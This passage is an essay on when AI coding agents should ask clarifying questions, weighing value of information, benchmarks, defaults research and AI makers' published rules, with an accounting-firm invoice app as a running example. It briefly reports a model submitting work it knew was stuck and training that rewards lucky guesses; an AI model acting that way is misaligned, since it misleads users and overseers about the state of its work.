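Here b is what the agent currently believes about the user's needs, and EU(a | b) is the expected result of action a under that belief. V(b) is the best expected result if the agent acts now. Each y is a possible answer to question q, p(y) is its probability, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The burden of the question on the user is c. If several questions pass, the agent asks the one whose expected benefit exceeds c by the most, then repeats the calculation.

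A common alternative, asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level, ignores the stakes. An agent that is 80% sure of both the date format and the database would treat the two choices alike. Dong and colleagues compared the approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

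### What an answer is worth to the firm

With a switching cost S of 70 (in thousands of dollars), the agent's best choice without asking is the flexible design, worth 89 against 76 for committing to the vendor's store. Suppose a partner could say for certain whether the firm will need cross-client reports. The agent would commit if the answer was no and build the flexible design if it was yes:

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 82 = 94.6

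The answer is worth 94.6 − 89 = 5.6, or $5,600. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes an equivalent method, calculating the expected regret of acting now. The flexible design wastes 8 if the reports are unnecessary, which has a probability of 0.7, so the expected regret is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.

This calculation includes only two designs. If the agent could also build on a relational database from the start, a perfect answer would be worth 8, so 5.6 is the more conservative estimate.

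No partner can be certain about next year, though. If the answer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the reports turn out to be needed, the expected result is 89.76 and the question is worth 0.76. The question loses so much of its value because a wrong "no" does so much damage. After hearing "no", the agent should still put the chance of needing the reports at about 10%, just under the 11% at which the flexible design becomes the better choice. Below about 77% reliability, the agent should build the flexible design whatever the partner says, so the question is worth nothing.

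| Chance that the answer is right | Value of asking if S = 70 | Value of asking if S = 22.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6 | 4.35 |
| 90% | 3.18 | 3.36 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 2.36 |
| 70% | 0 | 1.37 |

With S at 22.5, the agent would commit without asking, for an expected value of 90.25, and a perfect answer would add 4.35. Easier rewriting lowers the value of a perfect answer only a little. It makes a doubtful answer more useful, because the two designs are now almost equally good, so even weak evidence can change the choice, and a mistake does less harm.

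Asking usually costs much less than any of these figures except the zero. Suppose a question takes ten minutes of a partner's time at $200 an hour, and the reply takes a day to arrive. The ten minutes cost about $33, and so does another day of handling invoices by email at $1,000 a month. The firm therefore pays less than $70 for an answer worth $760 even in the worse of the two 80% cases. For the test runner, asking isn't worthwhile, because the expected cost of a later change is $30, which is less than the cost of the partner's time.

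### Facts that the user knows

The agent shouldn't ask the partner about the web framework, although that comparison alone might favor asking because the expected cost of change is $350. That figure is the most that a perfect answer could save, and the partner doesn't know which framework the firm might regret. An answer no better than a coin toss is worth nothing in any of these cases. Asking whether the firm would prefer Firestore or PostgreSQL has the same problem. An agent should ask about facts that the user knows, such as which reports the partners expect to want, and work out for itself which database suits them.

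The fact must also be able to change the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks around this distinction. In one, the agent blends ingredients for sweets using out-of-date prices. The true price of maltose changes the best blend. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best blend the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. Similarly, a plan to hire more staff at the accounting firm might raise the hosting bill on any database without affecting which one to choose.

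The four models in the study were poor at telling facts that changed the best plan from similar-sounding facts that didn't. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the former and 32% to 41% of the latter. A realistic calculation should also allow for imperfect answers. When an agent in the study proposed a wrong plan, human participants left the correcting fact out of their replies 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

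Whether the user can answer a question also depends on its wording. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions about bug reports that the reporter could probably answer with ones that the reporter couldn't. The answerable questions asked for something specific that the person could see or do, such as "Which Python version?" rather than "What is the optimal version?"

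The same paper estimated which missing information matters most. The researchers hid different kinds of information from 700 versions of real bug reports and recorded whether an agent still fixed the bug. They then calculated Shapley values, which measure each input's contribution to a result by averaging what it adds to every combination of the others. Error messages and similar signs of failure had the highest value, 0.183, followed by details of how to implement the fix, at 0.098. The program's expected behaviour scored 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. A new app has no error messages to ask about, but the method would be useful there if researchers hid facts about the user's future plans and measured how much work later changes took.

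An agent also shouldn't ask for what it can find out alone. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) rated a question highly only if the task required the answer, the user could supply it, and the agent couldn't find it in the conversation or through its tools. If the bookkeeping program's manual gives its import format, the agent should read the manual before asking the partner.

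Zhang and colleagues also tried applying the value-of-information rule directly. They adapted Dong and colleagues' method to customer service and shopping, with the model estimating the value of its own questions. This didn't reduce the burden on users, and the questions helped less for each unit of attention they used. The rule may be sound, but it will give poor results if the model's probabilities are poor. A firm limit of one to three questions per task worked better, reducing the burden by 36% to 73% while agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%.

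### How much clarification helps coding agents

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much asking helps on projects that clients had paid for. Its tasks are 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, rebuilt so that agents could do the work without access to the clients' accounts. A coding agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, and then builds the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

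GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without any contact with the client, 49% with clarification, and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39%, and 71% in the same three conditions. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% after clarification.

In typical conversations, the agents stopped asking questions when only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements had been fully disclosed, depending on the model. The agents had been explicitly told to clarify important details, so the results show how much the answers help but not whether an agent would ask unprompted.

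The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents ask about choices that will limit the client later. Its hidden requirements cover what the software does and how other programs call it, and agents are free to choose the internal design. An invoice app could pass every test with either database, even if the agent never asked about future reports.

Other benchmarks do test whether agents decide to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each altered to have three to five gaps or contradictions that only a human could resolve. Four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. These were the leading models of early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

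*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on shortened versions of 500 real bug reports. The models almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged it, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strong the encouragement. When the models were required to interact, they solved up to 74% more tasks than without interaction. Most models couldn't reliably tell the shortened reports from the complete ones, so a general instruction to ask more may produce needless questions along with useful ones.

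All of these coding benchmarks used simulated users who had the missing information and gave it when asked. In Tang and colleagues' study, real people often left out the crucial fact, so the gains for real users are probably smaller.

### Looking first, then asking before the build

In the Upwork conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements that clients disclosed after their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. That alone doesn't prove that early questions are better, because the dates don't show when the freelancers began coding. But when Li and colleagues let two models ask questions throughout the build instead of only before it, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, though stronger models might keep track better.

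Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, suggest an upper limit on how much a late answer can help:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact. If 60% of the actions so far depend on a wrong answer, the correct one is worth at most 40% of its original value. The researchers measured this effect by supplying missing information at fixed points in agents' work. On short tasks using software tools, agents that received clarification of an unclear goal after 10% of the usual number of steps succeeded on 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. The success rate fell to 50% when the clarification came at 30% of the steps, and to 39% at 70%, about the same as with no clarification. Supplying missing details about which data to use helped until about halfway through.

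A late answer can be well worth having if the agent can still change the code. In the paper's results on repairing code, learning the goal after 90% of the steps still raised success from 46% to 71%. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that answers after the midpoint leave an agent worse off than no answer. In the invoice app, the number of steps the agent has taken matters less than whether clients have begun to upload.

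An agent that asks at the very start may not yet know what to ask. On the database tasks in *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* read the code before asking, and they learned nearly as much from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

The accounting firm's agent can apply both lessons by looking at sample invoices and the bookkeeping program's import format, drafting a plan, and then asking its questions before it builds anything that depends on the answers.

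### How training can reward guessing or needless asking

Many training tasks and benchmarks score only whether the finished code passes its tests. If a request doesn't specify whether a list should be in ascending or descending order, and nobody is available to answer, an agent that guesses passes half the time, while one that stops to ask never passes. Training on such tasks would teach an agent to guess. Trinh and colleagues point out that even when the agent can ask, a lucky guess earns the same score as getting the correct answer from the user.

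Guessing fails badly when an important detail is missing. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made short programming problems ambiguous and had GPT-4o solve them without asking questions. GPT-4o passed 9%, compared with 89% when the problems were clear.

Rewarding an agent for every gap it uncovers would create the opposite problem, because the agent could ask about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore use an F1 score, which falls when an agent asks many irrelevant questions. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

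They then trained a 32-billion-parameter open model with a reward of +0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final bonus for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had apparently learned a general ability to identify missing information.

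Ignoring the bonus, that reward makes a question worth asking whenever it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. The threshold is the same whether the gap concerns the date format or the database, but the firm would want the agent to ask about the database even if the chance were much lower.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues came closer to accounting for the stakes when they trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about bug reports. Its reward had four equal parts. The first penalised questions that the report already answered, and the second penalised stock questions that would fit any report. The third rewarded questions the user could answer, and the fourth gave more weight to the kinds of information with high Shapley values. The first part is needed because a model rewarded only for answerability could score well by asking only questions that the report already answered.

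A separate coding agent solved 22.4% of the tasks without any questions, 35.6% with an average of five questions from GPT-5, and 36.8% with an average of three from CLARITI. When the researchers removed the reward for answerability, the figure for CLARITI fell to 24.4%, so questions that users couldn't answer were barely better than no questions.

Neither reward covers choices that cause major rework a year later, because the training task ends long before then. A training task could include a later stage, as *SlopCodeBench* does. In that stage, the user could ask for cross-client reports, and the agent would lose reward for whatever it had to rewrite. The agent would then gain from asking about the reports at the start, and would lose a little reward each time it asked about something that never mattered.

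### Four ways to respond to a commitment

Once an agent has noticed a costly commitment, it can do more than ask or keep quiet. The table compares four responses.

| Response | When it fits | Example in the invoice app |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed silently | A mistake would cost less than the user's time to read about it | Test runner |
| Proceed and report | One option suits nearly everyone, or the user can still object cheaply | Storing amounts in whole cents |
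| Build a swap interface | A change is likely and costly enough to justify the interface, and the user can't settle the matter now | Database, if the partners can't predict their reports |
| Stop for sign-off | The user knows something that could change the choice, or only the user has the right to make it | Keeping client records in another country |

An agent should make most of the dozens of choices in an app without raising them with the partner. It can still record them in a file for the next developer.

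Instead of asking, an agent can make a choice and report the assumption behind it. It might choose the document store and tell the partner that it assumed nobody would need cross-client reports. This takes less of the partner's attention than a question that stops the work, but it helps only if the partner reads the report before clients start uploading. With S at 22.5, if the partner would always answer correctly but has only a 50% chance of reading the report in time, the report is worth about 2.2 instead of 4.35, which is still far more than the effort of writing it.

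A swap interface protects the firm even if nobody answers any of the agent's questions. By the earlier figures, it is worth building for the database if S is 70, but if S is 22.5 it is worth building only if it costs less than 6.75. The agent still needs to ask about old records and other companies' programs, because the interface can't replace those questions. If the agent builds one, it should tell the firm so that the firm knows the option exists.

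An agent sometimes needs sign-off even when the answer tells it nothing new. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) observes that an answer has no value as information if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authority to act, or the value of its later actions. An agent may be almost sure that the partners would accept a two-year hosting contract, but it has no authority to sign one without their permission. It also needs their permission to choose the database's permanent location if client records would leave the country, because the partners are legally responsible.

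An agent can also combine these responses. If the partner says the firm will "probably not" want the reports, the agent can build an interface that takes little work, tell the partner about it and carry on.

### When nobody is there to answer

Agents increasingly work for hours without supervision. If the partner has an agent start building the invoice app at ten in the evening and goes to bed, a question the agent asks at midnight gets no answer until morning. Li and colleagues designed *SWE-Clar* for clients who can't keep answering questions during a long build, and its results suggest that an agent should ask whatever it can before the user leaves.

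Several questions in one message are usually easier on the user than repeated interruptions. In *ClarEval*, GPT5-Coder tended to group its questions and needed an average of 1.5 turns to clear up a missing detail. Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4, because it often asked about one detail and identified the next only after getting an answer. Each question should still be short enough to answer separately. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare conversations with equal numbers of questions, and found that pointless questions made a conversation tiring, while long ones made little difference.

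Some questions will come up only after the partner has gone. The agent can then work on something else, such as the app's screens, and leave the database until morning. At $1,000 a month, ten hours of delay cost the firm about $14. There may even be no delay, because real clients can't use the app before the partner has tried it.

If the partner is away for two weeks, waiting costs about $460, still less than the $2,360 that an 80% reliable answer is worth when S is 22.5. When S is 70, the same answer is worth only $760 and the flexible design is a good alternative, so the agent could reasonably build that and let clients start. Where waiting costs much more, as for a shop whose site must open before a sale, the agent should take the best option it can still reverse and report what it assumed.

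For choices that need permission, the agent should finish everything else and stop, and it should not treat silence from someone who is asleep as approval. It must also mention its doubts in the final report, because otherwise a partner who receives the app in the morning would have no reason to suspect a problem. Some models fail to do this. In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures to follow task requirements in *HiL-Bench*, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

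### The case against asking

Agents often do well without asking. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that models that never asked a question still earned about 70% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. Some questions after the first few added very little. An interruption also disrupts a person for longer than it takes to answer, because they have to remember what the project was about and may lose track of other work. A person who is asked ten questions may answer all of them carelessly, including one about a choice that is hard to reverse, such as which database to use.

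Some users delegate these choices on purpose. A founder who wants to test an idea by Friday may tell the agent to choose everything, knowing that the result might need rebuilding. Asking again would ignore that instruction. But the instruction covers only what the founder could reasonably have had in mind, which probably does not include a two-year contract or storing customers' records abroad. The agent can make the technical choices itself and ask only about the few matters that need the founder's authority.

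The most serious objection is that the agent may judge better than the user. It knows far more about databases than the partner, and it may have read about thousands of firms whose needs changed in ways their owners didn't expect. Partners may be overconfident about their plans. With S at 70, if the partner's answer is right only 70% of the time and the agent always follows it, the expected result is about 87.3, worse than the 89 the firm would have had if the agent hadn't asked.

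The loss comes from obeying the answer, though. An agent that treats the answer as evidence would keep the flexible design in that case and lose only the few minutes the question took. This is another reason to ask about reports instead of databases. If the agent asks the partner to pick a database and then overrules the pick, it has wasted the partner's time and probably lost some goodwill. If it asks which reports the firm expects to need, it can weigh the reply against what it knows about similar firms and explain why it still recommends the flexible design. The partners may reject that recommendation, and are entitled to, since they will pay for the app and live with it.

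## How to present a choice so that approval means something

Asking the partner a question helps the accounting firm only if the answer depends on what suits the firm. If the partner would click "OK" for any database, the agent learns nothing from the click and the firm gets no protection, even if the choice turns out well. Research on defaults and on automated advice explains why people give such empty approvals so readily.

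### Defaults and automated advice

*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they counted as donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose without any default, and 79% chose to donate, so the opt-in figure understated how many people were willing to donate. Researchers could run the same comparison with coding agents by having some users choose a database with nothing preselected. They could then see whether the agents' usual picks match what users want, which they can't learn just from how often agents pick each database.

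*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of people choose an option when they have to opt in, that means roughly 77% end up with it when they have to opt out. The effect varied a lot between studies and was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. An agent's choice of database is often both, because the agent seems to know about databases and the app may already be running on the one it chose.

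People also rely too much on automated advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

A longer explanation may not help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. None of these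 experiments involved choosing a database, so they only suggest how a partner might react.

### How users respond to agents' requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts in which Claude Code asks permission to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the request came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

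The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to justify a change to its product. Still, they give an idea of how little a click can reveal. Suppose the partner approves the document store 97% of the time if it suits the firm and 86.4% of the time if it doesn't, which is how often the testers approved the dangerous command. The agent starts with a 70% chance that the firm won't need cross-client reports. After the partner clicks "OK", the chance is:

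0.7 × 0.97 ÷ (0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.864) = 72%

If the agent instead asks about the reports and the partner's answers are right 80% of the time, a "no" raises the chance to about 90%.

Users look harder at plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. People who ask for a plan probably intend to read it, and some rejections may be requests for small changes, so the gap between 3% and 39% exaggerates the effect of the format. But a plan describes what the user will get, and a partner can judge that more easily than a command.

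Prompts to approve commands are also disappearing. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have run in auto mode by default. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, so it guards against them much better than a tired person does. But installing a database library meets none of those criteria, so the partner will hear about that choice only if the agent raises it.

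Users often object once they can see a result. The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 coding sessions. In the sessions with Claude Code, which rarely asked for clarification, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. They pushed back about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code.

Even that much pushback doesn't catch everything. Changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 likely security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code people wrote themselves. The people in the data set are open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, and the largest group were experts who corrected details while keeping a steady goal. The partner at the accounting firm would notice a missing button, but probably not a security flaw or an unsuitable database.

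### What a useful notice contains

Asking "I'll use PostgreSQL, OK?" invites approval that means little. PostgreSQL may well be the better database for the firm, but the partner can't tell, and would probably have agreed to Firestore just as quickly.

A useful notice contains the choice, what it would rule out in the user's own terms, and the cost of changing it now and later. It also gives the latest sensible time to decide and the fact that would change the recommendation. For the invoice app, the agent could write:

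> Will you want reports that combine several clients, such as everyone's invoices and staff hours in one table? Is a merger with another practice likely in the next two years? If both answers are no, I'll keep the invoices in Firestore, which needs almost no upkeep. It shows one client's invoices easily but makes reports across clients difficult. If either is yes, I'll use PostgreSQL, which is good at such reports but needs a little more upkeep. If you can't say, I'll make the database easier to replace. Switching between the two costs less than $100 today. In a year it could cost $20,000 or more, mainly for converting old invoices and reconnecting other companies' programs. I need your answer before the first client uploads an invoice, which you've planned for Monday. Until then I'll build the screens with sample invoices.

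The agent asks its questions first, so the partner has to think about the firm before seeing a recommendation, as in the designs that reduced over-reliance. It also doesn't preselect an option. The partner can't reply with just "OK", because the agent needs answers about the reports and the merger.

The deadline is an event the partner can recognise, and it falls just before the choice becomes much harder to change. Stating how much work a change would take before and after the deadline explains why a choice that is trivial today deserves five minutes. The later figure is only an estimate, so the agent shouldn't present it as exact. The agent should also send these notices rarely, because a partner who got one for each of the app's dozens of choices would probably give the fiftieth no more attention than a fiftieth permission prompt.

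### Where to put the notice and the record

The notice and the reasons need to go in separate places, because the partner has to see the notice before clients start uploading, while whoever changes the app a year later will need the reasons.

| Place | Main reader | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Message or question tool | The partner | The questions, the costs and the deadline |
| Plan before the build | The partner or a developer | Costly commitments first, routine choices after them |
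| Decision record | Later developers and agents | What was chosen, why, and what would reopen the choice |
| Instruction file such as AGENTS.md | Every agent that works on the app | The rule that follows from the choice, with a link to the record |

A question tool lets an agent offer the user a short list of answers. It works well for the partner when the answers are facts about the firm, such as "We expect to merge", but poorly when they are product names with one marked as recommended.

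In a plan-then-build mode, the agent writes a plan and waits for approval before it changes any code. *Component-based Development for the Era of AI Coding Agents* (Bureš, Plášil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict version for small embedded devices. One agent helps the user write a specification of each component, and a second reviews it. A third agent generates the code only after the user explicitly approves the specification. Two more agents then review and test the code. If a later problem comes from the specification, the process goes back to the first step.

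Bureš and colleagues have tried this on one application with four components and call the evidence preliminary. They found that the reviewing agent kept raising minor technical issues when it should have stopped. A specification like theirs also covers details such as which task runs a callback. An engineer can meaningfully approve such a specification, but for the accounting firm the agent would have to pick out the two or three commitments that are hard to reverse and put them at the top of the plan.

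#### Decision records

*Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Nygard, 2011) proposes recording each important decision in a short text file kept with the code. The file has a title and describes the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old file and marks it as superseded. Nygard was worried that people who join a project and can't learn the reason for a puzzling decision can only blindly accept or change it. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions has the same problem.

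For the invoice app, the context section would include the partner's answers and their date. Nygard's format has no separate place for the cost estimate or the event that would reopen the choice, such as a signed merger agreement, so the agent should add both.

The format probably matters little if a strong model will read the record. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models with the same architecture in five formats, one of which combined diagrams, constraints and decision records. Average code quality differed between formats by 0.17 and 0.92 points on a ten-point scale for the two strongest models, and by 0.83 to 2.42 points for the other four. Each combination of model and format had only three trials, but an agent can reasonably write the record in plain prose, which the partners can also read.

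#### Whether instruction files match the code

Agents usually treat the contents of an instruction file as true. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked how far such files can be trusted. They collected 3,602 files, including AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, from early-2026 versions of 3,346 open-source projects. They extracted 41,090 statements about file and folder locations and 184 rules about which parts of a program may use other parts or an outside library.

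A program looked up each path, and the researchers reviewed by hand a sample of the paths it couldn't find. They estimated that 2.2% of the stated locations were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the projects' README files, which are written for human readers. When moved code made a stated location out of date, someone corrected or removed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same change that moved the code.

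The rules were less reliable. Existing code already broke at least 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One project, for example, banned a standard Go library from its business code, which imported it 107 times. Some of these rules described a migration that the team had started or hoped to make. A human newcomer would ask a colleague about the contradiction, but an agent has only the rule and the 107 imports to go on.

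If the firm's agent builds a storage interface, it will probably add a rule that only the storage module may use the vendor's library. That rule is useless if the nightly export already breaks it, so the agent should check the code before writing the rule and list any exceptions. It can also turn the rule into an automatic test that fails whenever a file outside the module imports the library, so nobody has to rely on a later agent obeying it.

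Ghimire and Damian could check only claims that a program can compare with code. Nobody has measured how often the reasons or cost estimates in such files are right, and often there are none to check. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular repositories in which 74% of the instructions to agents gave no reason, and earlier work that found decision records were rare in open source.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

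An agent's behaviour also depends on how its maker trains it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish the behaviour they aim for. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It should also take extra care with actions whose side effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

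OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two rules for agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent may act only within a scope of actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, which OpenAI compares to a consultant working under a contract. The agent should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible approaches. OpenAI's summary of its latest *Model Spec* update, dated 18 August 2026, mentions no change to either rule.

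Agents have a fairly weak duty to ask questions under OpenAI's Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's outline of the 2025 rules, lists stating assumptions and asking questions as a guideline, which context alone can override. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An agent could take a request such as "just build me something that works" as permission to choose the database.

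Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to keep working during long autonomous tasks and to avoid losing time waiting for a person. For example, Claude can find a way to ask someone a question while it works, or make its choices clear and reversible. The document asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

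OpenAI and Anthropic both want models to prefer reversible steps and tell the user about them. OpenAI puts more weight on what the user has agreed to, and Anthropic on keeping the work going without closing off the user's options. Either approach could justify the notice about the invoices. But OpenAI's examples of hard-to-reverse steps are single actions, and Anthropic's warning concerns destructive ones. A model could follow both and still commit the firm to a document store, because no single step looks irreversible. OpenAI's rule about costs comes closest to covering this case, if a $22,500 bill next year counts as a cost that the partner should agree to.

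These documents describe intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

### When the user cannot judge the matter

Even with a good notice, the partner can't check whether Firestore is bad at reports, or whether switching would cost $20,000 or $60,000. One view is that sign-off then only shifts blame, because the agent makes the decision but, if the database proves unsuitable, the record shows that the partner approved it. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, adds that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate when the overseers can't do the job.

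When an agent asks only "I'll use PostgreSQL, OK?", its partner has no basis for an answer. The agent would be more honest to choose the database and report the choice.

It is less convincing when the agent asks about consequences. Patients agree to operations they couldn't perform, because they can judge whether the likely benefit is worth the risk and the weeks of recovery. The partner knows better than any database expert whether a merger is likely. But a patient also depends on the surgeon giving honest odds, and the partner depends on the agent's estimates in the same way, however well the agent words the question.

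The agent can name someone qualified to check its technical claims, though no reviewer can say what reports the partners will want. A freelance developer could review the choice of database in an hour, and a lawyer could say whether client records may leave the country. If the developer charges $200, the review pays for itself if it has about a 1% chance of preventing a $22,500 mistake. The agent should give the developer the firm's needs before its own recommendation, because experts can defer to a machine too. A second AI model would be cheaper, but it may share the first one's defaults.

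If nobody suitable is available, the agent can choose the more reversible course. In the firm's earlier figures, the flexible design was worth $1,250 less than committing to the document store if a later switch costs $22,500, but $13,000 more if it costs $70,000. The partner can't tell which estimate is right, and the agent may not be sure either. The flexible design is the better choice if the higher estimate has at least a 9% chance of being right. This assumes the design makes a later switch free, so the true threshold is somewhat higher. The argument fails where flexibility is expensive or where every option is hard to reverse, as with the permanent location of the firm's database.

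The decision record also offers a practical answer to the objection about blame. In it, the agent can separate what the partner said about the firm from what the agent claimed about the technology. If the firm merges after the partner had ruled that out, the partner's forecast was wrong, but if the firm switches as planned and the bill is three times the estimate, the agent's estimate was wrong. The record should make the agent's error clear even though the partner approved the choice.
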